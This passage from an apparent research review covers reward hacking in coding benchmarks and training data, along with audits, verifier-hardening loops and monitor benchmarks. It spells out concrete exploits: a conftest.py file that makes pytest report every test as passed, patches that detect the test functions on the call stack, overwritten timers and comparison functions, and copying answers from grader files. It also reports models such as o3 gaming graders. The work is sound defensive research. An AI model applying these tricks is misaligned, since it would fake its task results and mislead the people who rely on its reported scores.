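Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern on KernelBench and SETA. On 53 KernelBench tasks, blind attacks almost never succeeded after the loop, but attackers with the verifier's code still succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Separation on these tasks also moved the timing into an outside process. On 155 SETA tasks, unhinted attacks succeeded 20% to 35% of the time after the loop, and attacks with the code succeeded 66% to 74% of the time. Benign solve rates also fell most on SETA, where Gemini's dropped from 92.5% to 84.5%.

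### One large repair or many small ones

A developer could also collect many exploits first and fix them together. To test this, Zeng and colleagues gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task, using as many as 45 attempts, and had the fixer make a single repair. They did this with and without the validation checks and tested the repairs against Opus 5.

| Method | Benign solve rate | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Attacks with the verifier's code |
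|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| Loop, after 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Loop, after 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| Loop, after 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The full loop did better than either single repair, but it cost about six times as much in model fees ($153 compared with $25). Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the extra spending may explain part of the gap. The results after two rounds suggest that spending doesn't explain the whole gap. By then the hacker had made at most six attempts per task, and the loop was already doing better on all three kinds of attack than the single repair with checks.

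On a task that requires fixing a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, the loop found further exploits by attacking its own repairs. At first, the system copied the agent's whole working folder, so an agent could submit its own version of the tests. The fixer limited the transfer to one file and supplied trusted tests. The hacker's code then disabled the NumPy function that those tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but the hacker found a way to overwrite that too, so the fixer moved the comparisons directly into the tests. Later rounds dealt with invented answers, skipped tests and early exits.

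The single repair also added trusted tests, but they still depended on NumPy's function. The loop had found that dependency by attacking its own repaired verifier, and had removed it. Opus 5, with access to the code, defeated the single repair in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

The success rate of blind attacks hardly fell after the fifth round, while attacks with access to the verifier's code were still becoming less successful at the fifteenth. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports quicker results with a similar method, using BenchJack, an automated auditor that can also patch the flaws it finds. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, BenchJack cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of them it left no hackable tasks within three rounds.

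Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the hacker–fixer loop to audit tasks. Each repair makes old scores out of date, and the Terminal-Bench 4.0 release notes explain how version numbers now show this. If a release changes only the verifier, for instance to remove an exploit, the maintainers regrade old runs, but if it changes the agent's environment, the agents have to run again.

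### Can weaker models harden graders against stronger ones?

Both papers claim that weaker models can harden verifiers against stronger ones, and call this weak-to-strong hardening. It would be useful if true, because developers have to build graders before the models that will be tested on them exist. In the October experiments, Opus 5 could initially hack 295 tasks across the three benchmarks without hints. After weaker models had hardened the verifiers, it failed to hack 201 of those tasks in three attempts at each.

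The comparison favours the weaker model, however, because it reads the verifier and gets many rounds, while the stronger attacker usually sees only the task. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code from the in-loop hacker, Opus 5's unhinted success rate after hardening was 25.8%, about twice the rate for the full method. When they gave the stronger attackers the code as well, the defenses failed about half the time. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that a weaker model with access to the grader's code can protect the grader fairly well against a stronger model without that access.

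The loop's verdict of "robust" also depends on which hacker it used. In one KernelBench task, a kernel had to average a large array of numbers. The hacker found five exploits, the last of which computed the right answer once and returned a stored copy in every timed run. The fixer responded by supplying new inputs for each run. The loop stopped after the hacker then failed three times, but Opus 5 found another exploit. Its kernel did the calculation on the CPU and sent only trivial work to the GPU. Because the verifier timed only the GPU, the kernel appeared extremely fast.

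Neither team trained a policy against a hardened verifier. Zhong and colleagues argue that they could fairly reuse one set of attacks for every version of the verifier, because a blind attacker gets no feedback and would have submitted the same code each time. That holds for a benchmark that an agent takes once. During reinforcement learning, a policy never sees the verifier's code, but over thousands of attempts it learns from the reward which ones passed. It therefore has more information than the blind attackers and less than the attackers who could read the code, and those two groups had very different success rates.

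## Checking repair tests by running them: an audit of SWE-bench Verified

The hacker–fixer loops relied on a language model to decide whether an attack that passed was a hack. When a bug has a known fix, running code can answer much of that question. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran the passing patches alongside the developers' fix to see whether they behaved alike. Rajan also ran the tests that a model had written to block the exploits, and most of those tests failed on the correct solution.

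### Running two patches on the same inputs

The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and was told that its exploit must not be that fix. It proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan ran 127 patches. The 25 that passed were for 14 different tasks.

A patch that passes may still be right, so Rajan checked these 25 in two stages. First, a program compared each patch's changed lines with those of the reference, ignoring spacing and comments, and five patches matched. For each of the other 20 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the issue described. The script ran twice on the reference, and inputs that gave two different results were dropped so that randomness wouldn't be mistaken for a difference between patches. The script then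 ran once on each candidate patch. If any result differed from the reference's, Rajan counted the patch as an exploit and the task as hackable.

In one task, for example, the web framework Django had to handle a memoryview, a Python object that gives access to raw bytes. The test's sample data happens to be the word "memoryview". The table compares the reference patch with three patches that passed, on that sample and on two other inputs chosen for this report as examples.

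| Patch | "memoryview" (the test) | "hello" | Bytes that are not valid text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | memoryview | hello | The same bytes |
| Always returns "memoryview" | memoryview | memoryview | memoryview |
| Decodes the bytes as text, then encodes them again | memoryview | hello | Error |
| Copies the bytes with a different function | memoryview | hello | The same bytes |

The test accepts all of them, but only the last patch behaves like the reference. The issue was about binary data from a database, so the patch that decodes the bytes as text fails on the case the user reported.

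Of the 20 patches, 18 differed from the reference on at least one input. These 18 came from 11 of the 49 tasks, so 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. In the other three tasks with a passing patch, only the true fix had passed. Without the comparison to the reference, those three would also have counted as hackable, and the rate would have been 28.6%.

This approach, called differential testing, follows *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which introduced PatchDiff, a tool that has a language model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. In one example, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user had switched off automatic evaluation. A coding tool's patch skipped the check in that mode, and the existing tests passed. PatchDiff wrote a test that creates a point with an imaginary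 coordinate. The reference patch correctly rejects the point, but the coding tool's patch accepts it.

But a difference in behaviour does not prove that a patch is wrong. PatchDiff found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches from three coding tools, but when the researchers inspected 77 of those patches by hand, they judged only 28.6% certainly incorrect. Rajan's sample also has doubtful cases, such as a patch that handles the empty list named in the issue, while the reference handles any empty collection. Counting only patches that looked like hacks to a human reader lowers the rate from 22.4% to 16.3%.

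### A fix that works only during the test

The oddest exploit was for a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. Astropy converted certain arrays to a special type when a user added them to a table, and the task was to stop this. The exploit inspects the call stack, which lists the functions that have been called but have not yet returned. It skips the conversion only if either of two test functions is on the list, so the bug remains for every other caller.

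This patch behaves correctly whenever those two test functions are running, so adding more arrays to them would not expose it, but calling the same code from a separate script does.

### Why the rate depends on the attacker

Rajan repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using the same prompt, and then three more times without showing it any of the reference. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks that were hackable, averaged over each set of three runs for Sonnet 5.5. The last column counts only differences on an input that the issue describes.

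| Attacker | Any difference | Difference on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same throughout, so "22.4% of tasks are hackable" means little unless we know which model attacked and what it could see. As on Terminal-Bench, repeated attempts exposed more hackable tasks. With the reference, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each run and 35 different tasks across all runs. Every attacker saw the tests, unlike a policy in training. Rajan used the first 50 tasks in order, minus one whose reference failed in the test setup, so the sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

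If weak tests inflate scores, ordinary models should do better on the hackable tasks. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, they scored 28.6 percentage points higher on those tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. But most of this gap reflects tasks that are easier to pass in general. In its first run, Sonnet 5.5 found a passing patch, right or wrong, for 32 tasks, including all 28 that it hacked, and those 32 show nearly the same gap. Rajan then pooled the three runs, compared hackable tasks with equally passable ones, and still found a modest excess (p = 0.014).

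### Attackers that return the true fix

Hiding the reference fix from the attacker seems like the fairer test, since a policy in training can't see it either. But hiding it also led the attacker to reproduce the fix more often. Of the 91 patches that passed without access to the reference, 28 matched it apart from details such as spacing, compared with 6 of the 141 that passed with access.

Many fixes are a line or two long, so the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. An attacker that cannot see the correct fix cannot be sure of avoiding it. The model sometimes identified its own patch as correct, labelling one supposed exploit a "minimal true fix". Rajan notes that the model may also have reproduced some fixes from its training data, since SWE-bench Verified is public. An audit that counted every passing patch from this attacker as an exploit would have been wrong about nearly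 a third of them.

### What a repair test has to do

After an audit finds an exploit, someone has to add a test that blocks it. Under Rajan's rule, the new test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the exploit. Running it on both gives one of four results.

| On the reference | On the exploit | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Blocks the exploit, so it can stay |
| Passes | Passes | Blocks nothing |
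| Fails | Fails | Blocks the exploit but also rejects the right answer |
| Fails | Passes | Rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one |

Neither run is enough alone, since a test with a typing error fails on everything and a test that checks nothing passes on everything.

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write repair tests for 11 tasks, eight of them truly hackable. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result on the reference, 65 (61.9%) failed. Each of the six failures examined closely came from an ordinary bug in the test. For example, one test imported a class incorrectly, and another expected Django's `escape` function, which encodes HTML, to decode it. Sonnet 4 was an old model by then, and a newer one might make fewer such mistakes, but running a test on the reference takes little effort whichever model wrote it.

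### How often the judge was wrong

The repair procedure also used a judge, which read each test and exploit and decided whether the test would block the exploit. Over four versions of the procedure, the judge gave 92 positive verdicts. Rajan could check 61 of these by running the code, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of those cases the test failed on the reference, and in the other 16 it passed on both the reference and the exploit.

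Three of the four versions discarded tests that failed on the reference before the judge saw them. That removed the first kind of error, but 16 of the 42 verdicts (38%) that Rajan could check in those versions were still wrong. In the version without this filter, the judge reported that seven of the eight hackable tasks were repaired. Running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs, for the Astropy task with the call-stack exploit.

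Running code can also give misleading results if the wrong code runs. Rajan found two such faults in the audit's own software. A later experiment had overwritten the file of exploits, so three versions of the repair procedure wrote tests against 20 exploits, 19 of which were not the verified ones. A script for applying patches also skipped any part that did not fit, then ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message. The corrected software stops with an error if it cannot apply the whole patch. The first version of the paper had reported nine of 11 tasks repaired, based on the judge's verdicts.

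### Verified repairs, and what the rule leaves out

The November 2026 version of the paper applies the rule on a larger scale. Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the training data of an open coding model, and 290 of them now have a test that passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix. For the other 34, none of the tests the models wrote met both conditions.

Rajan also attacked SWE-Bench Pro V2, which engineers had spent 404 hours repairing, and found hacks on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two arguments in the test. All 23 tasks received a verified test.

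The rule checks a test against only one right solution and one wrong one, so a test can satisfy it and still misjudge others. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They had coding agents write tests for 619 issues, then ran those tests on tens of thousands of patches, using the benchmarks' official tests to decide which patches were right. The tests by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent on their main measure, failed on the original code and passed on the reference solution for 59.3% of issues. For only 9.2% of issues did they also accept every right patch and reject every wrong one. That standard is strict, since there are about 45 right and 89 wrong patches per issue, but the tests also did poorly on average, rejecting 88.6% of wrong patches and accepting only 50.2% of right ones.

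In one case, the issue was that the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several addresses. The agent's test also checked for an error when the list was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected an otherwise fine patch. The reference solution raises that error, so checking the test against it alone could not have revealed the problem. Replaying other known solutions, as the later version of the hacker–fixer loop does, is more likely to catch it.

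### Wrong fixes in training data

The 324 wrong fixes come from SWE-smith, a project that makes tasks by inserting bugs into working code. It released 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work) used to fine-tune the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers kept each trajectory because the final patch passed the tests, so any wrong patch that passed became a training example.

In the main analysis, Rajan took patches whose text differed from the reference, one per task, and got a clear result for 873. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Most of the remaining differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. One wrong fix detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Another removed the security checks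 from a service that issues login tokens.

A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. Of the 60 fixes the first model judged wrong, the second also judged 56 wrong, and it found 32 more. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. In R2E-Gym, another public training set, the rate was 5.4% based on the first model's verdicts.

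These percentages are rough. The 873 patches come from 12 of SWE-smith's 123 code repositories, which Rajan did not choose at random. No person labelled any of the cases. Claude models wrote all the scripts and reviews, and these models may make the same mistakes. The denominator excludes patches identical to the reference, so the rate across all the training data would be slightly lower, but a script that tries a dozen inputs will miss some wrong fixes.

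### Do such leaks matter in training?

A few per cent of wrong examples might do no harm. The first version of Rajan's paper called for an experiment comparing training on faulty tests with training on repaired ones, all else equal, and Zhang (2026) ran one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang preregistered the experiment, setting the main comparison and the criterion for success before collecting the data.

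Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. The reward in one arm came from MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, while the other arm used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem instead. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with the same problems and random seeds. Zhang then scored both arms on 292 new problems, using only the larger kind of test suite.

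The models trained on the stronger tests did better by 0.20 percentage points. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.75 points (the upper 95% bound), half the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance. Two other small models also stayed within the margin.

The weak tests rewarded wrong code. Training reward was 8.37 points higher in the arm that used them. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, and found real bugs in 47.57%. The remaining failures had other causes, such as faults in the stronger tests.

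Zhang's explanation is that these bugs gave training little to amplify. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests did not grow. On the problem that produced the most of these bugs, all 55 wrong programs were different. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), described in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the policy could instead reuse a trigger such as the word "python" everywhere. When their verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy levelled off too early but did not collapse. They also found that a verifier with a lower error rate could do more damage than one with a higher rate, depending on which wrong answers it accepted.

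Zhang's result does not show that leaks are harmless in general. The models were small, the problems took a few lines of code, and the experiment could not reliably detect a true difference of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. Runs of 800 steps with two of the models showed no growth in the problem, but a rise of four points in one of them would probably have gone undetected. The models also had little to exploit beyond gaps in the tests, whereas an agent working in a real project has many more ways to pass.

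Two later studies on real software projects had conflicting results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 tasks, with and without extra tests on 143 of them. The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. Adding them changed scores by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, well within the variation between three runs. But both benchmarks' own tests accept some wrong patches, so a model could stop writing such patches without its score changing. The training records suggest that this model had barely changed, since it passed the extra tests at most 1.8 points more often than a model that had never trained on them. Removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes raised scores more, by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks.

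*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit from stronger tests. A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. It solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps with the strengthened tests, but never more than 55.5% in 350 steps with the originals. An auditing model had found the original tests too loose on every one of these tasks, so loose tests were far more common than in the other study, which may explain the different result. Chance may also explain it, since most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* rest on a single run.

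The strengthened tests also met only part of Rajan's rule. Each suite had to pass the reference and reject the original, unfixed code, but unfixed code is much easier to reject than a clever wrong patch. Liu and colleagues added a check against actual shortcuts only after training, and ran it on 20 tasks. The gain is evidence that the stronger tests gave a better reward, but it doesn't show which exploits they stopped.

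## Classifying exploits by mechanism

Stronger tests help catch wrong patches, but they don't help against copied fixes or a judge that accepts a single colon as an answer. Several research groups have classified exploits for different purposes, and their categories do not always show how to fix an exploit.

### Sorting by what the policy exploits

In their survey, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University distinguish four levels of reward hacking. At the feature level, a policy exaggerates a surface trait that raises the score, such as length or politeness. At the representation level, it takes a shortcut that scores as well as real work, for example by guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning. At the evaluator level, it exploits the blind spots of a particular judge or reward model. At the environment level, it changes the tests, logs or tools that the score depends on.

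They explain all four with what they call the proxy compression hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many qualities at once, such as truth, tone and safety. If z stands for these qualities, x for the prompt and y for the answer, the true value of the answer is

r*(x, y) = f(z; x, y)

No grader can measure all of z, so it computes a simpler score

e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

where C loses information. Answers of very different quality can then get the same score. In the train puzzles, for example, a general rule and the line "train0 is eastbound" both earned a pass, so the reward gave the policy no reason to prefer the rule.

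According to the hypothesis, training then pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. Fixing the grader may not stop this, because the policy adapts to the fixed version, and the policy and grader can end up with the same blind spots.

The hypothesis describes preference scores and rubrics well, but it fits tampering less well. Running time is a good measure of a GPU kernel's speed. The KernelBench exploit that stopped the clock worked because the submission could replace the timer, not because the measure left something out. Protecting the timer helped, but a richer score would not have.

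The level of exploit a policy uses seems to depend at least as much on what it can access as on how capable it is. Wang and colleagues present the levels as an escalation, in which more capable policies move from surface features to the environment, but the cases do not follow that order. Wu and Tang's models, with only 3 and 4 billion parameters, rewrote their own tests because the researchers had given them write access. The goblins, a surface feature, appeared in OpenAI's leading models.

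The levels can still help with a repair. Wang and colleagues divide sycophancy into a surface form and a deeper form. In the surface form, the model inserts phrases such as "you're right that". In the deeper form, it builds an argument around the user's belief and leaves out the evidence against it. A simple penalty can suppress the phrases but won't correct the slanted argument.

### Sorting by the flaw in the grader

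Wang and colleagues at Berkeley, who built the BenchJack auditor, started from the benchmark instead of the policy. They traced reported hacks to eight design flaws. The agent and the grader may share an environment, or the agent may be able to reach the reference solution. The grader may run the agent's code, pass unfiltered text to a judge, match strings too loosely, check the wrong property, or rely on output that the agent could have altered. The agent may also have permissions it does not need, such as network access.

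Each of these flaws suggests its own repair, and the team turned the flaws into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. BenchJack uses the same eight flaws to guide its search. It found 219 instances of them in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. Some flaws are harmless alone. For example, an open network connection lets an agent copy the answer only if the answer is online.

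EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a collection of coding problems that covers 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty verifier, which is vulnerable to that exploit but not to the others. A secure verifier also checks every answer. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the faulty verifier but fails the secure one, although some of these answers are honest attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

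EleutherAI later published a list of the flaws. One verifier counts skipped tests as passed. Another gives the expected output to any function that accepts a certain named argument. A third recalculates the expected output from the same input object after the submission has run, so the submission can alter the input to suit its answer.

### Training on some exploits and testing on others

Because djinn separates exploit types cleanly, researchers can test whether a model that learns some types will also use others. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded with about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Every problem description contained a hint about the flaw,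 so the models had less to discover than they would in an ordinary environment.

In the later experiment, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on 14 types of exploit and measured how often it used ten others. The rate rose from about 0.03% of attempts to 61%. However, the write-up's descriptions of the training data are inconsistent, and one lists the test problems as the training set, which makes the result weaker evidence.

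Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on many varied, hackable coding environments. The hacking carried over partly to environments unlike those in training, though the models sometimes missed shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers. A developer who has patched 13 flaws therefore cannot assume that a model trained before the patches will not exploit a fourteenth.

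### Sorting by what the agent did

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, classifies exploits from the record of an agent's commands and file changes. The six categories are:

- using leaked information
- tampering with the evaluation
- skipping required steps
- gaming a parser or a stand-in metric
- tailoring answers to the visible checks
- disrupting the evaluation

In one task, the agent had to filter a 50-megabyte log and list certain IDs. OpenAI's o3 searched the task folder, found a file belonging to the grader and copied the precomputed IDs from it. Thaman classifies this as leakage, so the repair is to remove the agent's access to the folder. After that change, the same agent completed the task legitimately.

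The label is less helpful for an exploit by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had to prepare data, then train and evaluate a model. It read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never loads the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. Thaman classifies this as skipping steps, which describes what the agent did but not the flaw in the checker. The checker tests too little, and the repair is to make it load the model and recalculate the results on hidden data.

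Fixed rules assign the categories. If a run fits several, the rules record them all and select a main one by a set order of precedence. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels. In the three mislabeled runs, the agent had listed a folder's contents but never used the leaked file. None of 50 unflagged runs contained a hack. Changes to the environment, such as removing the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without lowering task success.

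*Terminal Wrench*, the dataset of hacks on command-line tasks, has eleven categories. Bercovich and colleagues often assigned several to one run, so the 3,632 hacks have 6,447 labels in total. The most common category, "hollow implementation", covers solutions without real logic. It describes the result but not why the tests accepted it, so a developer still has to look for the flaw in the tests.

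### TRACE: 54 types of coding exploit

Classifications can also help developers test monitors, the models that read an agent's work and flag cheating. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, introduced TRACE, a set of 517 coding sessions. Its 54 types of exploit fall into four groups according to what the agent targets:

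- **The test suite**, for example by replacing an assertion with one that is always true.
- **The quality of the solution**, for example by adding pointless comments to raise a style score.
- **Sources of information**, for example by searching the web for the exact problem and copying the solution.
- **The running system**, for example by filling a cache with the expected results.

Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write whole sessions, including the user's messages and the output of the tools, so no agent earned a reward in them. They gave the model a type of exploit for each session with a hack, and had it write honest sessions too. Three software engineers checked whether each session was realistic, whether it contained a hack, and what type of hack it was. They accepted about 81% of the sessions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 on whether a session contained a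 hack and 0.82 on the type. The final set has 268 sessions with hacks and 249 without.

The best monitor, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, and gives the hacked and honest sessions equal weight. A monitor that labeled all 517 sessions honest would score about 33%, so 45% is a weak result. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed most of the hacks, although it had written the sessions.

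The categories predicted which hacks the models would recognise. Deshpande and colleagues also scored how well each model's description of a hack matched its type, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were between 0.6 and 0.95 for exploits of the test suite, but between 0 and 0.4 for style manipulation, leaked information and misused tools. A developer who tests a monitor only on exploits of the test suite would therefore overestimate how well it recognises hacks overall.

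### RH-Detect: eleven datasets in six categories

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets, including TRACE and *Terminal Wrench*, into one benchmark of 92,761 rows. It sorts the behaviour into six categories: style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. It also tests language models as monitors on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. The table gives the accuracy of five models on every category except sycophancy, which appears only in multiple-choice questions, and these were not part of the test.

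| Category | Examples, at most | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | 334 | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 57.8% |
| Style gaming | 2,261 | 95.3% | 94.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 66.2% |
| Deception | 407 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 90.6% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| Evaluation gaming | 1,976 | 90.5% | 91.7% | 86.8% | 78.8% | 85.6% |
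| Environment exploitation | 43 | 72.1% | 67.4% | 72.1% | 53.7% | 79.1% |

Four of the models get nearly perfect scores on reward tampering, but all 334 examples come from one source, the *Countdown-Code* testbed. A run there counts as a hack if the agent removed one particular check from the test file. The result shows that monitors can spot that edit, but it may not hold for subtler tampering. Environment exploitation has too few examples to support any firm conclusion.

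The same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT than on the other four sources, while GPT-5 Nano was 9.4 points more accurate. MALT is a dataset of agent runs from METR, and both sets consist of long sessions in which an agent uses tools over many turns. Length and tool use may explain the drop, but the sources also differ in their tasks, mix of categories and labelling methods, so Quan and colleagues report the drop without assigning it a cause.

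They also fine-tuned a small model to give a yes-or-no verdict, holding out each of the six sources in turn for testing and training on the other five. Fine-tuning made the model better at ranking hacks above honest work on five of the held-out sources but clearly worse on the sixth, so the datasets were not interchangeable even though they shared a format.

### Overlaps, disagreements and motives

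The `conftest.py` exploit, which makes pytest report every test as passed, shows how much the classifications differ. The Berkeley team made it work on SWE-bench with nine lines of code. It works because the benchmark restores its own test files before grading but keeps files the agent created. The table shows where the exploit fits best under each classification.

| Classification | Basis for sorting | Place of the `conftest.py` exploit |
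|---|---|---|
| Fudan survey | What the policy exploits | Environment level |
| BenchJack | Design flaw | Shared environment, and trust in output the agent can alter |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | The agent's actions | Tampering |
| TRACE | The agent's target | The running system, or arguably the test suite |
| RH-Detect | Type of behaviour | Environment exploitation or reward tampering |
| djinn | Flaw in one verifier | No exact match |

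Only BenchJack's labels and the djinn types identify what a developer needs to change. The djinn types are so specific that the list will always lack some variants.

RH-Detect's categories also overlap, which affects its results. Editing a test file so that it always passes counts as reward tampering if the run comes from *Countdown-Code*, but as evaluation gaming if it comes from TRACE. Differences in accuracy between those two categories are therefore partly due to differences between the datasets.

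People and models apply some labels less consistently than others. The engineers who reviewed TRACE rejected more sessions for subjective types, such as needlessly complex code. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the same model three times on the same sessions, its verdicts always matched for programs written to fit particular test cases, but matched only 57.1% of the time for manipulation of the running system. Some of TRACE's types, such as repeated code and wasted memory, may just be bad programming, and the models tended to classify them that way.

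Other categories mix the mechanism with a motive. In one RH-Detect example, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file and then makes up plausible guesses. The benchmark classifies this as deception, but the fix is to move the file, as with any other leak. *Terminal Wrench* has a category for presenting an exploit as legitimate, which applies to 38 runs. The mixing does less harm there because a run can also have a label for the exploit itself.

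EleutherAI's later experiment gives a good reason to record motive separately from mechanism. Early in training, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits had reasoning with no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", and they looked accidental. Later in training, this was true of only 16.7% of 192 exploits. The verifiers had the same flaws throughout, so the same patches would have stopped both the accidental and the deliberate exploits.

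A symptom is not a reliable guide to the mechanism behind it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that when a measure fails once people optimise for it, each diagnosis needs evidence of the mechanism itself. For example, long answers can result from a reward model that has learned to favour length, or from a rubric that mostly rewards answers for what they include. Correcting the reward model would not fix the rubric.

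### The cases by the part that failed

For choosing a repair, the most useful question is which part of the grading process failed. In the cases so far, it was one of five:

- **Criterion:** the grader correctly applies a standard that omits part of the goal.
- **Learned score:** a reward model or judge gives a score or verdict that the answer does not deserve.
- **Test coverage:** the tests check too few inputs or properties.
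- **Harness:** the submission can interfere with the software that runs the tests and records the results.
- **Access to answers:** the agent can reach the solution or the hidden tests.

| Case | Part that failed | How it came to light | Patch that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles for points | Criterion | The agent never finished the race | Reward progress along the course |
| Medical rubrics that mostly reward inclusion | Criterion | Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model | Also grade whether each sentence is necessary and correct |
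| Train puzzles answered with a list of names | Criterion | Researchers renamed the objects | Require answers to pass under new names |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Learned score | Word counts, then matched comparisons | Remove the reward signal and filter the training data |
| Reward models biased on length or confidence | Learned score | Tests with altered answers | Correct the score, then look for new biases |
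| Gibberish that reward models score highly | Learned score | A policy trained to find such answers | Retrain with those answers marked as rejected |
| Master keys, such as a lone colon | Learned score | A training run collapsed | Train the judge on empty answers, then search for new keys |
| Nested if-statements in Gaia2 | Learned score | The agent's messages during training | Add a second check on style |
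| Wrong answers accepted in self-play | Learned score | A hidden answer key | Have the judge commit to its own answer first |
| Rubric criteria credited but not met | Learned score | A panel of stronger judges | Use a more accurate judge |
| Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench's tests | Test coverage | Running each patch and the reference on the same inputs | Add a test that passes on the reference and fails on the exploit |
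| Disk monitor that relies on file names | Test coverage | Researchers told agents to cheat | Test with neutral file names |
| Fake virtual display | Test coverage and harness | Researchers told agents to cheat | Take real screenshots with trusted tools |
| Equality object, early exit and `conftest.py` | Harness | Researchers knew of them beforehand | Run the solution in its own process and folder, and compare results outside |
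| Models that rewrite their own tests | Harness | Researchers allowed it on purpose | Withhold write access |
| Stopped clock on KernelBench | Harness | Attacks on the verifier | Save the original timer before loading the submission |
| Replaced test script on Terminal-Bench | Harness | Researchers described the exploit | Grade the outputs in a fresh container |
| Fixes copied from Git or the web | Access to answers | A public bug report, a sudden jump in scores and audits of runs | Delete later commits and restrict the network |
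| Hidden tests left in a container | Access to answers | New attempts after a first repair | Delete the copy and try again |

Some of these placements are debatable. The train verifier's criterion omitted generality, but the flaw could also be classified as a missing test with other names. The fake display has two entries because its verifier relied on programs that the agent could replace, and also checked for signs of a display without checking that the display worked.

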